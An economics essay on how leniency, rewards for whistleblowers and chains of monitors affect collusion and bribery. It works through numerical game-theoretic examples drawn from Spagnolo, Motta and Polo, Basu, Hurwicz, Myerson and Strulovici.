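Suppose two colluders, who could be firms, officials or AI agents, each gain 30 from a secret deal. The authorities discover it with probability 0.2 and fine each of them 100, so the deal is worth 30 − 20 = 10 to each. Without leniency, a colluder who reported the deal would only make both fines certain.

The principal now promises immunity to whoever reports first. If only one colluder reports, that colluder gives up the gain and ends with 0, while the partner pays 100. If both report, each has an even chance of being first and expects to lose 50.

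| | Partner stays silent | Partner reports |
|---|---|---|
| Stay silent | 10 | −100 |
| Report | 0 | −50 |

Silence is still a Nash equilibrium, because a colluder whose partner stays silent gets 10 by staying silent too and 0 by reporting. A race to report is also an equilibrium, so each colluder now has to guess which of the two the other expects. Silence is the better choice only for a colluder who is at least 83% sure that the partner will also stay silent, whereas without leniency a colluder did not need to trust the partner at all.

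A reward has a stronger effect. If the first to report receives more than 10, each does better by reporting whatever the partner does, so silence is no longer an equilibrium. Both would expect to race to report and end up worse off, so they would not make the deal.

*Divide et Impera* (Spagnolo 2004) shows that the principal can pay such a reward out of the fines on the other members. If the fines are high enough, this deters collusion completely without any spending on detection. In Becker's theory that is impossible, because a fine has no effect if nobody is ever caught. In the game, if there were no chance of detection, silence would be worth 30, and a reward of 31 taken from the partner's fine of 100 would still break up the deal.

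The reward must not exceed the fines that pay for it. If the reward were 120 and the fine 100, two partners could take turns reporting each other and together gain 20 each time. This cap matters when the partners expect to do business for years. If they expect 15 more deals worth 10 each, staying silent is worth 150. The largest reward that a fine of 100 allows is then too small, so the principal has to raise the fine.

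Spagnolo also finds that immunity without a reward can deter collusion in three ways. A cartel member that undercuts its partners' price can report them at the same time, keeping the extra sales without risking a fine for its earlier part in the cartel. Reporting can also protect it from the partners' revenge. Finally, immunity makes joining a cartel riskier, as in the game. Spagnolo's survey chapter, *Leniency and Whistleblowers in Antitrust*, adds that this risk grows more when only the first reporter qualifies. If a betrayed partner could report second and get the same immunity, it would lose only the gain from colluding.

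### When leniency makes collusion cheaper

Leniency also lowers the punishment colluders expect. Motta and Polo (2003), in *Leniency programs and cartel prosecution*, study firms that can anticipate this. An authority opens a review of an industry with some probability, and if no firm confesses, it proves its case with some further probability. The firms can agree to collude and never confess, or to collude until a review opens, confess together for a reduced fine, and resume colluding once the case is closed.

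An invented example with the same gain of 30 and fine of 100 shows both effects. The authority cancels the fine for everyone who confesses after a review has begun, but they lose the gain.

| | Strong authority | Weak authority |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a review | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Chance of proof if nobody confesses | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Value of colluding without leniency | 30 − 40 = −10 | 30 − 10 = 20 |
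| Value of colluding with leniency | 0.5 × 30 = 15 | 0.75 × 30 = 22.5 |

Leniency brings back the collusion that the strong authority had deterred. It also makes the cartel that the weak authority already faced slightly more profitable, but that cartel now ends in a confession 25% of the time, whereas the authority used to prove its case only 10% of the time. Confessions also shorten investigations, so staff can open more of them.

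Motta and Polo conclude that an authority should offer leniency only if it lacks the resources to deter cartels outright, and that it should then cancel the fine completely. An authority can also be too weak for leniency to work. If the chance of proof were 0.2, firms under review would still expect 30 − 20 = 10 from staying silent, so none would confess.

They also find that leniency has no effect unless it covers firms already under investigation. Spagnolo traces this to their assumption that a firm which undercuts its cartel can no longer be convicted of having belonged to it, and so has no fine to escape by reporting. Without that assumption, immunity for firms that report before an investigation also works. In practice, investigations seem to prompt most confessions. Marx, Mezzetti and Marshall estimated in 2015 that 80 to 90% of American applications for leniency arrived after an investigation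 had started.

Spagnolo describes work with Paolo Buccirossi showing that moderate leniency can also enforce one-off bribes that would otherwise fail for lack of trust. An owner who pays an inspector in advance risks the inspector taking the money and reporting the breach anyway. Without leniency, the owner cannot credibly threaten to expose the inspector, because the owner would be penalized too. Immunity removes that penalty and so makes the threat credible. Rewards for reporting remove this side effect, because an owner who can earn money by reporting cannot credibly promise to keep quiet even if the inspector keeps the bargain.

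### What happened to cartels

It is hard to tell whether leniency works, because nobody can count the cartels that remain secret. A rise in confessions could mean that the authority is catching a larger share of cartels or that there are more to catch. *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement* (Miller, 2009) addresses this problem with a model of how discoveries should change over time. Discoveries should jump at first if a new policy improves detection, and later decline if it also deters new cartels. The pattern in all American cartel indictments over 20 years was consistent with better detection and more deterrence.

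Other studies are less encouraging. Levenstein examined more than 500 American cartels prosecuted between 1961 and 2013 and found that the stronger amnesty of the 1990s had no significant effect on how soon cartels broke up, though it had some association with fewer cartels forming. Brenner found no significant increase in deterrence after the European Union introduced leniency in 1996. All these studies infer the number of hidden cartels from those that came to light.

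Researchers can see every cartel that forms in a laboratory experiment. *Fines, Leniency and Rewards in Antitrust* (Bigoni, Fridolfsson and colleagues, 2008) reports one with 390 participants in Stockholm and Rome. Pairs of participants acted as competing firms and chose prices from 0 to 12. Each earned 100 points if both charged the competitive price of 3, and 180 if both charged 9. But a participant who undercut a partner charging 9 could earn 296 and leave the partner with 20.

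A pair who agreed to discuss prices counted as a cartel. In sessions with a cartel law, the authority detected each cartel with probability 0.1 per period and fined both members 200. Participants could also report their own cartel, either secretly while setting their price or openly after seeing the other's price. In some sessions a lone reporter paid the full fine, in others the reporter paid nothing, and in others the reporter received the partner's 200 fine.

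| | Share of pairs in a cartel | Chance per period that a member reported the cartel | Average price |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cartel law | 96% | – | 4.9 |
| Fines only | 58% | 9% | 5.3 |
| Immunity for a lone reporter | 26% | 51% | 4.8 |
| Reward for a lone reporter | 23% | 94% | 4.0 |

Immunity more than halved the incidence of cartels compared with fines alone, but average prices were about the same as with no law at all. The cartels that formed charged more, an average of 7.0 against 5.0 without a law. Bigoni and colleagues think this is because betrayal had become so costly that people who wanted to keep a profitable partner stuck to the agreed price. About 70% of those who undercut their partner under immunity also secretly reported the cartel, and the two hardly ever cooperated again.

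Under fines alone, cartel members evidently used the law against collusion to discipline one another, and their reports kept cartels together. When only one member cheated, the other reported openly 29% of the time, even though the reporter also lost 200. To test whether these reports mattered, Bigoni and colleagues ran further sessions in Rome in which nobody could report. The average cartel price was 3.6 in those sessions, compared with 5.0 in the Rome sessions that allowed reports.

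Rewards worked best. Participants reported 118 of the 120 cartels in the same period the cartels formed, and only one pair never reported. Some participants seem to have formed cartels just to report the other member. Pairs could have taken turns collecting the reward at no net cost, but none did. Students who cannot talk freely may be slower to find such a scheme than managers who have worked together for years, so a real programme should still keep the reward below the total fines.

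A related experiment by Le Coq and Spagnolo supports the idea that immunity works through distrust. Under immunity, a high fine strongly deterred cartels even when the authority had no chance of detecting them on its own. The trust game gives the same result. With no outside detection, a member stays silent only if they are at least 63% confident that their partner will too when the fine is 100, and at least 83% confident when it is 300.

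### Should the law punish only the person who takes the bribe?

In 2011 the economist Kaushik Basu, then chief economic adviser to India's finance ministry, applied similar reasoning to what he called harassment bribes, which officials demand for something a citizen is already entitled to, such as a licence or a tax refund. He proposed to make paying such a bribe legal, double the penalty for taking it, and return the money to the payer if the official is convicted.

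Suppose an official demands 20 for a licence, and the law fines both sides 50. Once the licence has arrived, the applicant would lose 50 by reporting the bribe, so both want to keep it secret. Under Basu's rule, the applicant would get the 20 back by reporting, and the official would pay 100. An official who expects to be reported will not ask for the bribe.

One objection is that a refund of 20 is little compensation for months of dealing with police and courts. Applicants may also need the same official again next year. If few people report for these reasons, the reform could backfire, because it removes a legal and perhaps a moral reason to refuse to pay. It could also expose honest officials to false accusations from applicants they turned down.

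*Letting the Briber Go Free* (Abbink, Dasgupta, Gangadharan and Jain, 2014) tested the proposal in a laboratory experiment. It found that immunity for the payer could significantly reduce corrupt demands, but the effect was weaker when payers had little to gain financially from reporting or when officials could retaliate.

Basu's rule would not help with bribes that hide a real breach. A plant owner who paid 50 to avoid a loss of 100 would recover the 50 by reporting the inspector but then lose the 100, so the owner would stay silent. Legalising the payment would only remove one of the risks of bribery. To get a report, the principal would also have to forgive much of the penalty for the breach, which brings back Motta and Polo's problem that lower penalties encourage offences.

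China's 1997 criminal code has elements of both approaches. Someone who is extorted into paying and gains no improper advantage has not committed bribery, and other bribers who confess before prosecution can have their punishment reduced or cancelled. Maria Perrotta Berlin, Bei Qin and Giancarlo Spagnolo studied the reform using data on prosecutions. As with cartels, a fall in prosecutions might mean less bribery or just fewer people willing to report it, so it doesn't show on its own whether the reform reduced bribery.

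### Protecting witnesses from retaliation

Retaliation is hardest to prevent when only one or two people could have made the report, because a promise of anonymity gives them little protection. The only witness to a police officer's misconduct on patrol may be the officer's partner, and an insider who reports a state's hidden weapons programme may be just as easy to identify.

Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2014), in *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing*, propose to protect whistleblowers by making it unclear whether anyone reported. In their model, an official decides whether to be corrupt, and a colleague who observes this can report it. The principal has only the colleague's word and decides whether to intervene, for example by opening an investigation. The official can see an intervention but not the report, and can threaten in advance to harm the colleague if the principal intervenes.

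In one numerical example, the official gains 5 from corruption and loses 10 if an intervention follows. The colleague gains 4 from an intervention if they reported the corruption, and 1 if they stayed silent. The official loses 20 for each unit of harm they inflict on the colleague.

If the principal intervenes after every report and never otherwise, an intervention proves that the colleague reported. The official can therefore silence the colleague just by threatening a harm slightly above 4. No intervention follows, so the official can be corrupt safely and never has to carry out the threat.

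Now suppose that the principal intervenes after 50% of reports and in about 5.2% of cases with no report. The official can still silence the colleague by threatening a harm of about 4.3. But the principal will sometimes intervene anyway, and the official must then carry out the threat to remain believable. The official loses about 87 by doing so, plus 10 from the intervention, so the expected loss is 0.052 × 97, or about 5. This cancels the whole gain from corruption. Letting the colleague report would also lead to an expected loss of 5, since half of all reports lead to a loss of 10.

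If the principal acted on every report but still intervened in only 5.2% of the cases with no report, corruption would become profitable again. An intervention would be stronger evidence of a report, so the official could silence the colleague with a slightly smaller threat, at a cost of only about 4.8. To act on every report and still deter corruption, the principal would have to intervene in about 5.4% of the cases with no report. Ignoring half of the reports therefore spares some honest officials an investigation, although the difference in this example is small.

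A government that ignores accusations at random will look as if it is protecting the culprits. Chassang and Padró i Miquel suggest randomizing when the report is recorded instead. The witness would privately choose between two lotteries, one with a 50% chance of triggering an intervention and one with a 5.2% chance. The government would act on the result without learning which lottery the witness chose. It could also act on every report and accept the additional investigations.

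In Britain, the panel that reviews company accounts used to investigate only after a complaint, so a company under investigation could easily suspect its own auditor of complaining. Around 2005, the panel also began to examine 180 to 270 companies a year without waiting for complaints, and complaints rose from an average of 4 a year to 50. Chassang and Padró i Miquel, who give this example, treat the figures as only suggestive because accounting standards were changing across Europe at the same time.

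A lack of complaints is therefore poor evidence of honesty. Chassang and Padró i Miquel cite a study in which 99.1% of eBay ratings were positive, and they attribute this to buyers and sellers fearing retaliation for negative ratings.

They also show how a principal can learn from reports that it cannot verify. It should first find a ratio between its rates of intervention with and without a complaint at which people are willing to complain, and then raise both rates in proportion. Suppose it raises them from 30% and 3% to 60% and 6%, and the share of witnesses who complain falls from 20% to 8%. An official's ability to silence a witness depends only on the ratio, which has not changed, so at least 12% of officials must have stopped being corrupt.

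### Paying for information without buying lies

If the principal often intervenes without a report, a malicious witness who falsely accuses an honest official can also deny having reported. Frequent interventions also make honesty less rewarding if they are unpleasant even for the innocent, which in some cases increases corruption. Motta and Polo avoid the issue by assuming that the authority never convicts an innocent firm.

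Rewards tempt informants to lie, just as they tempt inspectors to frame people, and the principal can again respond with penalties. If an informant receives 50 for an accepted report and loses 20 for a rejected one, lying is profitable on average if the authorities accept more than about 29% of false reports. A principal that offers a larger reward must therefore check reports more carefully. Penalties for rejected reports also deter truthful informants whose evidence is weak.

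Aubert, Rey and Kovacic (2005), in *The Impact of Leniency and Whistleblowing Programs on Cartels*, argue that rewards for individuals, including employees, can deter collusion more effectively than reduced fines for firms. A firm in a cartel has to keep every employee who knows about it quiet. If ten employees know and each could collect 20 by reporting, the firm would have to pay them 200 in total to stay silent. The drawbacks they consider are that a firm may keep unsuitable staff because they know too much, or avoid legitimate cooperation with competitors that an employee could misreport as collusion. According to Spagnolo, they conclude that a reward can be set so that only truthful reports pay, provided the authorities do not make mistakes too often.

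The United States already pays informants on a large scale. The False Claims Act rewards people who reveal fraud against the federal government. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, pays informants between 10 and 30% of the money it collects in cases with sanctions above $1 million. The Commission's enforcement results for fiscal year 2024 list $255 million in awards and more than 24,000 tips, over 14,000 of which came from two people. Informants earn nothing unless their information leads to a successful case, so worthless tips take up staff time but earn no reward. These totals do not show how much fraud the awards prevented, because they leave out companies that stayed honest for fear that their employees would report them.

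## What did Hurwicz say about who guards the guardians?

A leniency programme works only if the authority cancels the informant's fine and collects everyone else's. Bonds, rewards and audits also need officials to administer them, and most of the models assume that these officials do their jobs. Leonid Hurwicz, who shared a Nobel prize for founding mechanism design theory, thought his own field made the same assumption. He raised the problem in a 1998 working paper, which he revised for his Nobel lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?* (2007).

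### Designing rules backwards

A mechanism specifies which moves people may make and what outcome follows from each combination of moves. In an auction for a painting, the moves are bids, and the outcome is who gets the painting and at what price. The mechanism doesn't include what the bidders want, because a designer can change the rules but not people's preferences. Once economists add preferences, they have a game and can look for its equilibrium.

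As Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2018) explain in *The Hurwicz Program, Past and Suggestions for the Future*, Hurwicz started from the desired result and asked whether any mechanism has an equilibrium that produces it, whereas the usual approach was to start from an institution and ask what it leads to. His approach became implementation theory.

One of mechanism design's early successes concerned public goods. If residents pay for a streetlight according to how much they say they value it, each has a reason to understate that value. In the 1950s the economist Paul Samuelson suspected that every decentralised scheme would have a similar flaw. But in 1977 Theodore Groves and John Ledyard designed a mechanism, for three or more people, whose Nash equilibria are efficient. Participants only have to name a number within certain limits, and don't have to reveal what they want.

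Some economists thought that such an equilibrium needs no enforcement, because nobody gains by changing their own move. Hurwicz replied that this is true only of the moves the rules allow. A resident could also refuse to pay, and the treasurer could keep the money. The theory assumes that people consider only permitted moves and that somebody gathers the information, transfers the money and delivers the outcome.

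### The legal game and the true game

Hurwicz called the game with only permitted moves the legal game, and the game with every move people can actually make the true game. For example, suppose two owners run plants on the same lake, and each earns 80 before dealing with the plant's waste. By law, an owner must either install a filter, which costs 20, or pay the town 30 to treat the waste. The town prefers filters, so it has set the fee above the cost of a filter. But an owner can also dump the waste at night, which costs nothing and does 30 of damage to the other owner.

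| Owner's move | Other owner obeys the law | Other owner dumps |
|---|---|---|
| Install a filter | 60 | 30 |
| Pay the fee | 50 | 20 |
| Dump (illegal) | 80 | 50 |

In the legal game, both owners install filters, as the town intended. In the true game, each owner gets 20 more by dumping than by installing a filter, whatever the other does, so both dump and end up with 50 each instead of 60.

Hurwicz defined enforcement as successful when illegal moves in the true game are less attractive than legal ones. In the strong version, every illegal move is worse than some legal move, whatever other people do. He thought this might be too demanding, since a normally law-abiding person may see no advantage in obeying the law when everyone else breaks it. He suggested that a weaker definition would be more reasonable but did not supply one.

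Either way, a designer has to know the true game to check whether enforcement will succeed. Postlewaite and Schmeidler doubt that a designer can know it for something as large as a constitution. The delegates who wrote the American constitution could not list everything future officials might do, and much of their debate was about what would happen under different rules.

### Obeying because others obey

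Myerson (2009) proposed a weaker definition in *Fundamental theory of institutions*, a lecture in Hurwicz's honour. Rules are enforceable, in this sense, if everyone does best by obeying when everyone else obeys. Formally, for each person i, each combination c₋ᵢ of legal moves by the others and each illegal move dᵢ, there must be a legal move cᵢ such that

Uᵢ(c₋ᵢ, cᵢ) > Uᵢ(c₋ᵢ, dᵢ)

where Uᵢ is what person i gets.

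Suppose the town fines dumpers 100. Inspectors catch a lone dumper 40% of the time, but if both owners dump, they catch each one only 10% of the time because it is hard to tell whose waste is whose. An owner who dumps alone then expects 80 − 40 = 40, less than the 60 from installing a filter. If the other owner dumps too, dumping brings 50 − 10 = 40 and installing a filter brings only 30. The law is therefore enforceable by Myerson's definition but not by the strong one. To satisfy the strong definition, the inspectors would have to catch each owner more than 20% of the time even when both dump.

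Trockel and Haake (2017), in *Thoughts on Social Design*, object that weak enforcement fails if people can coordinate on an illegal equilibrium that suits them better. The two owners have no reason to do so, because they would get 40 each instead of 60. But if the pollution harmed only the townspeople, an owner with a filter would get 60 whatever the other did, and if both dumped, each could expect 80 − 10 = 70. An owner who dumped alone would still get only 40, so the law would satisfy Myerson's definition. Myerson's definition has the same weakness as Nash equilibrium in the models of bribery, where honesty can be an equilibrium without being collusion-proof.

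Trockel and Haake also point out that Myerson's definition doesn't account for uncertainty about which legal move others will make. Suppose an official earns 10 for correctly guessing which of two lawful routes a convoy will take, nothing for a wrong guess, and 7 for an illegal move whichever route the convoy takes. An official who knows the route does best by obeying, but one who thinks the routes are equally likely expects only 5 from obeying and so does better by breaking the law.

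Under Myerson's definition, many different constitutions are possible in the same society. If two councils both claim to govern, and soldiers punish anyone who obeys the council that most people reject, then it is best to obey whichever council others obey, so either council's rules would be enforceable. Myerson considers this an advantage, because real institutions depend on tradition and ideas of legitimacy, which could make no difference if the true game had only one solution. He compares a constitution to what the economist Thomas Schelling called a focal point, a solution that people choose because they expect one another to choose it. Anyone can write a rival constitution, but acting on it is treason as long as people expect one another to follow the old one.

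Mailath, Morris and Postlewaite (2016) take this reasoning further in *Laws and Authority*. Passing a law does not change what anyone is physically able to do. If tax collectors, judges and jailers all behaved as if the law required people to pay 12.27% of their income, people would pay it, whether or not the law existed. For many years Connecticut had a law against contraceptives that almost everyone ignored. People in California went on applying Mexican law long after the United States took the territory. Shared expectations can support criminal authority too. A frail Mafia boss can order a murder because the man he orders to do it expects other members to kill him if he refuses.

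Unlike Hurwicz, Mailath and colleagues assume that people care only about physical outcomes, so nobody in their model obeys a law out of guilt or respect for it.

### Ways out of the infinite regress

The town's inspectors are players in the true game too, and an owner might pay them to look away. A second layer of inspectors could watch them, but someone would have to watch that layer too. Hurwicz contrasted Juvenal's question about the guards with an older view in Plato's *Republic*, where a character says it would be absurd for a guardian to need a guard. He thought Juvenal was too pessimistic, since people do enforce many rules reasonably well. He described several ways the chain of guards might end, supporting them with examples and informal arguments but no proofs.

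Physical devices, which Hurwicz considered perhaps the least important, can replace some guards. He mentions spikes that slash the tyres of drivers who leave a car park by the wrong exit, and tribes in what is now Washington state that left offenders on an island too far from shore to swim back. These examples assume that nobody can be paid to remove the spikes or send a boat. Someone may also have to decide whom to use a device on, as the tribes did with the island.

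Hurwicz put more weight on people he called intervenors, who uphold the rules out of conviction. Their preferences must rule out breaking the law, and they must have enough power, money or prestige to discourage corruption among lower guardians. He believed such people are rare but exist, and cited judges who honestly try to apply the constitution as they understand it. He said that well-functioning societies try to choose judges and rulers from among them. He did not explain how to recognise them, which is difficult if dishonest candidates want the same jobs.

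Even without intervenors, ambition may be enough to make officials expose corruption. In one of Hurwicz's examples, members of an agency took bribes and passed a share to their supervisors, who passed a share to their own supervisors. Higher judicial officials then set up a sting operation that led to arrests. The officials were not elected, but the operation advanced their careers and protected them from blame, so Hurwicz thought it reasonable to believe that they acted out of self-interest. He names neither the agency nor the officials. Ambition has this effect only if exposing corruption helps an official's career, and that depends on who decides promotions. If those people were also taking a share of the bribes, an ambitious official would do better to keep quiet.

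### Can voters be the last guardians?

Hurwicz's most detailed argument is about elections. Suppose police officers and their supervisors are both corrupt, but the supervisors are elected. Citizens suffer when the police ignore crime, so they have a reason to vote the supervisors out, and supervisors who want to stay in office have a reason to make the police do their work. Nobody needs to guard the voters, because they are protecting themselves. The argument assumes that elections are free, that voters know enough to blame the right people, that they will remove corrupt officials, and that the next official will expect to be removed for corruption too.

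Levine, Weinschelbaum and Zurita (2025) test the last of these assumptions in *Corrupt Voting*. In their model, a single rational voter represents the electorate. Some politicians are honest, and others take bribes when they benefit from it. A politician has one chance per term to take a bribe of random size. If the politician takes it, the voter may or may not find out. The voter does learn whether the politician is the corrupt type, and then decides whether to replace the politician, at a cost, with someone who may also be corrupt.

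If voters cannot commit in advance to how they will vote, elections do not deter any bribes. Once voters know that a politician is corrupt, they learn nothing about the future by catching that politician taking a bribe. They compare the cost of a replacement with the chance of getting someone honest, and they reach the same decision whether or not they saw a bribe, so a corrupt politician loses nothing by taking every one.

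In one of their numerical examples, rescaled here, bribes range from 0 to 100, and each bribe costs voters as much as the politician gains from it. A new politician is honest with probability 0.2, and an honest one stays honest from one term to the next with probability 0.8. Voters who cannot commit in advance will replace a politician they know to be corrupt only if doing so costs less than about 40. The example sets that cost at 150, so they keep the politician.

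Voters do better if they can commit to removing corrupt politicians who are caught taking a bribe and keeping those who are not. Corrupt politicians then refuse small bribes so that they are still in office when a large one is offered. If 20% of bribes are discovered, the model's formulas imply that a corrupt politician refuses bribes below about 49. The average amount taken per term falls only from 50 to 38, because corrupt politicians still accept the largest bribes.

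Better monitoring can make voters worse off, because they have to replace politicians more often. In the same example, voters are best off when about a quarter of bribes are discovered. If more than about half are discovered, voters would do better to go back to keeping every corrupt politician. They could avoid this loss by committing to forgive some of the bribes they discover.

Levine and colleagues suggest that a constitution could make the commitment for voters by barring anyone convicted of corruption from high office. But someone would then have to convict the politician and enforce the ban, so voters would no longer be the last guardians.

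The negative result of Levine and colleagues depends on voters learning a politician's type whether or not a bribe comes to light. They contrast it with a 1998 model by Banks and Sundaram, in which voters judge politicians by their performance. Poor performance then suggests a bad politician, so voters have a reason to remove the politician even if they never promised to. The 1998 model is closer to what Hurwicz had in mind, and to the many cases in which a scandal is the first sign that an official is corrupt.

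Levine and colleagues review mixed evidence from Brazil. Ferraz and Finan found that published audits affected mayors' election results, and that mayors who could run again tended to be less corrupt. But Boas, Hidalgo and Melo found that voters who would punish a corrupt mayor in a hypothetical case did not do so in real elections, where they also cared about jobs and health services. In *Corruption and the Voter's Decision*, De Figueiredo also observes that voters dislike corruption but often re-elect corrupt politicians. Elections therefore help check corruption but are unreliable as the final safeguard.

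### Three guards in a circle

Hurwicz also suggested arranging guards in a circle, with no one at the top. Guard 1 watches a treasure and guard 3, guard 2 watches guard 1, and guard 3 watches guard 2. He said this works if watching people is enough to keep them honest. That assumes much of what he needed to show, because a guard may watch a colleague steal and say nothing.

Suppose each of three guards can gain 40 by stealing part of the treasure or taking a share to ignore a theft, and loses 100 if the next guard reports it. A guard who expects to be reported will stay honest. But if all three agree to divide the treasure, nobody reports anyone and each gains 40. The circle of guards is enforceable by Myerson's definition but open to Trockel and Haake's objection.

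Myerson adds that guards in a circle must know a great deal about one another. To judge whether guard 3 is doing the job, guard 1 must know what guard 2 has been doing, including how well guard 2 watches guard 1. Myerson concludes that the members of a ruling group must judge accusations against one another together. If they allowed a wrongful judgement, they would stop trusting one another and might all lose their privileges. Such a group needs no higher court, but its members must value their position enough to protect it. They could also still agree to exploit everyone else.

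Neither Hurwicz nor Myerson proves that purely selfish guards would report one another truthfully, a question that Strulovici (2020) takes up formally in *Can Society Function Without Ethical Agents?*

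## Can monitors keep one another honest if none of them is ethical?

In Strulovici's terms, monitors are ethical only if they care whether their reports are true. A prosecutor who wants a conviction regardless of guilt is not ethical in this sense, and neither is an inspector who cares only about pay. If no monitor is ethical, each one's only reason to be honest is what other people might report later.

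### Bribes passed up a chain

An inspector who has taken a bribe may later have to negotiate a bribe to a supervisor who found out. Basu, Bhattacharya and Mishra (1992), in *Notes on bribery and the control of corruption*, pointed out that earlier models had ignored this, and built a simple model of it. In their model, the first bribe depends on how much the inspector expects to pay the supervisor, which depends on how much the supervisor expects to pay the next person up.

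In an invented version of the plant example, bribes reach the recipient in full and the two sides of every bargain split the gain equally. The next inspector up discovers half of all bribes, and an inspector reported for taking one loses 100. That next inspector takes bribes too, under the same conditions, and the chain never ends. If every bribe is b, an inspector who accepts one expects to pay 0.5b to the inspector above. The owner would pay up to 100, so they settle halfway between the two amounts:

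b = (100 + 0.5b)/2

This gives a bribe of about 67, compared with 50 if nobody watched the inspector. The offence becomes more expensive even though nobody in the chain ever files a report.

Even supervisors who take bribes can stop the bribery below them. If an inspector reported for bribery lost 300, bribes between inspectors would be 200. The plant's inspector would then pay the supervisor 100 on average, which is the most the owner could offer, so any penalty above 300 would prevent the first bribe. With an honest supervisor, any penalty above 200 would be enough.

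A smaller reward can also be enough to deter bribery when inspectors form a chain. Suppose the penalty is 100 again and every inspector earns 50 for a report. An inspector who takes a bribe expects to lose 50, whether the supervisor reports it or demands a bribe, so even a bribe of 100 leaves only 50, the same as the reward. Without a supervisor, the reward would have to be 100. *Audit hierarchy in a corrupt administration* (1998) credits Basu and colleagues with the general conclusion that a small reward can stop a large leak, because each person in a chain usually keeps only a small part of the bribes.

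These results take the 50% chance of discovery as given. When Mishra lets a lone officer choose how hard to look, crime never disappears, because an officer with no offenders to catch earns neither bribes nor rewards and stops looking. Sanyal (2000), in *Income tax evasion and bribe chains*, finds that when taxpayers and auditors meet repeatedly, rewards for detecting evasion cannot keep taxpayers honest, even if other auditors check the first ones. Rewards based on the tax collected can keep them honest, probably because honest taxpayers still bring in tax when there is no evasion left to detect. The number of levels in the hierarchy then affects only the government's net revenue. This remedy requires a result that the principal can count, such as tax collected, and a plant that obeys the rule doesn't produce one.

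### Why rewards have to grow

*Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains* (Strulovici, 2021) studies a chain in which monitors decide for themselves whether to investigate. The first monitor can investigate a suspect at a cost c. If the suspect is guilty, an investigation finds proof with probability λ. The monitor then either closes the case or accuses the suspect, with or without proof. After an accusation, a second monitor can investigate whether the first had proof, and either closes the case or accuses the first of lying. A third monitor checks that accusation, and so on. Monitor n earns a reward Rₙ for making an accusation and pays a penalty Pₙ if accused by the next monitor.

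A monitor who discovers a lie can offer to hide it for a payment. The liar would pay up to the full penalty, so to prevent collusion the principal has to set

Rₙ ≥ Pₙ₋₁ + αₙ₊₁Pₙ

where αₙ₊₁ is the probability that the next monitor falsely accuses this one. The reward has to cover the previous monitor's penalty plus the risk of a false accusation.

A large reward also tempts monitors to accuse people without looking, just as it tempts inspectors to frame the innocent. Let βₙ₊₁ be the probability that the next monitor investigates and reports truthfully, and δₙ₊₁ the probability that the next monitor makes an accusation whatever the facts. A monitor who invents an accusation then pays the penalty with probability λβₙ₊₁ + δₙ₊₁. Unless

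Rₙ ≤ (λβₙ₊₁ + δₙ₊₁)Pₙ

the monitor will always make an accusation, and the accusation will mean nothing.

Because some liars escape, the second condition requires the penalty Pₙ to be larger than the reward Rₙ. But by the first condition, the next monitor's reward must be at least Pₙ. Since βₙ₊₁ and δₙ₊₁ cannot add up to more than 1, it follows that

Rₙ₊₁ ≥ Rₙ / (1 − (1 − λ)βₙ₊₁)

so rewards grow whenever detection is imperfect and the next monitor sometimes investigates honestly.

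Suppose an investigation costs 1 and detects a lie with probability 0.8, and the principal cannot pay a reward above 100. Penalties cannot exceed 100 either, because the next monitor's reward has to match them. A monitor will spend 1 on an investigation, instead of accusing blindly, only if an honest check by the next monitor is likely enough to make lying costly. Because the penalty is at most 100, the next monitor has to investigate honestly at least 1% of the time. An honest check misses 20% of lies, so at least 0.2% of liars escape and rewards have to grow by at least 0.2% a round.

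For example, a reward of 50 must be backed by a penalty of about 50.1. The next monitor can then collect a bribe of up to 50.1, so its reward must be at least that large, which in turn requires a larger penalty. Even at the slowest possible growth, a reward that starts at 1 passes the cap of 100 after about 2,300 rounds. If monitors investigated honestly half the time and accused blindly the other half, rewards would grow by 11% a round and pass the cap after 44 rounds.

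Strulovici proves that with a bounded budget and no collusion, no monitor in the chain ever investigates truthfully. Once the principal cannot raise the reward any further, some monitor will either close the case without looking or make an accusation regardless of the facts. The monitor before saves the effort of investigating, because the result cannot affect what happens next. The same reasoning applies to each earlier monitor, back to the first.

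A real case would almost never reach round 2,300, and few inspectors would consider what might happen if it did. The proof requires only a small chance of getting there, but it assumes that all the monitors reason perfectly and know that the others do too. The proof is therefore weak evidence that an actual chain of three or four monitors will collapse. But it shows that adding more selfish monitors cannot replace an honest one at the top, because someone in the chain always has to be honest without sufficient reward.

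The result also depends on letting a monitor who finds nothing close the case without being checked. Strulovici sketches an extension in which the next monitor also checks clean reports, and some penalties must still grow without limit if investigations are poor. If a check exposes 40% of false accusers and 40% of monitors who hid evidence or did not look, penalties must grow by at least 25% a round along some path. But this argument for growing penalties fails if the two percentages total 100% or more, as they would with the 80% detection rate in the example. A principal with good investigators should therefore audit clean reports as well as accusations, although Strulovici does not prove that this is enough to keep monitors honest.

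### When the evidence runs out

Even if monitors cannot bribe one another, they may run out of evidence to check. Strulovici (2020) calls this information attrition and introduces it with a doping test in which an athlete gives two blood samples. One laboratory tests the first sample, and if the result is positive, another laboratory tests the second.

Nobody can contradict the second laboratory, because no blood is left. If it would gain publicity from a positive result, it can report one without risk, and if a sports federation wants the athlete cleared, it can report a negative one just as safely. If it has no preference, it saves the cost of the test and makes up a result. The first laboratory knows that the second one's report will not depend on the blood, so its own reward cannot depend on whether it told the truth, and it has no reason to run its test either.

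Even a thousand samples would not help, because each laboratory would have a reason to test its sample only if a later one might test another. The last laboratory would therefore not test, so neither would the one before it, and so on back to the first. Strulovici proves that nobody investigates whenever there is an upper limit on the amount of evidence, whatever rewards and penalties the principal chooses. Investigators don't have to know how much evidence there is for this to happen. For each number k there is a threshold, and nobody investigates if the probability of at least k pieces of evidence is below the threshold for even one k.

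Evidence can also disappear without anyone testing it. In 1973, CIA director Richard Helms ordered the destruction of all documents on the agency's mind-control experiments. Strulovici also discusses the 1933 fire at the German parliament building. All but one of the Nazi stormtroopers allegedly involved died in a purge, and the state executed the man convicted of the arson. Fritz Tobias, an influential historian who argued that this man had acted alone, kept an affidavit that contradicted him hidden in his files until his death.

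The result reverses if investigators can always check again, as with a mathematical proof or the weight of an electron. The principal can then reward investigators whose reports agree with what later ones find. For example, suppose there are two possible answers, equally likely at first. Each check costs 1 and gives the right answer 80% of the time, and checking continues until one answer leads by two reports. The first investigator's report will agree with the final verdict 84% of the time if the investigator checks and 62% of the time if the investigator guesses. With a reward of 5 for agreement, an investigator who checks earns 3.2 on average after the cost of checking, and one who guesses earns 3.1.

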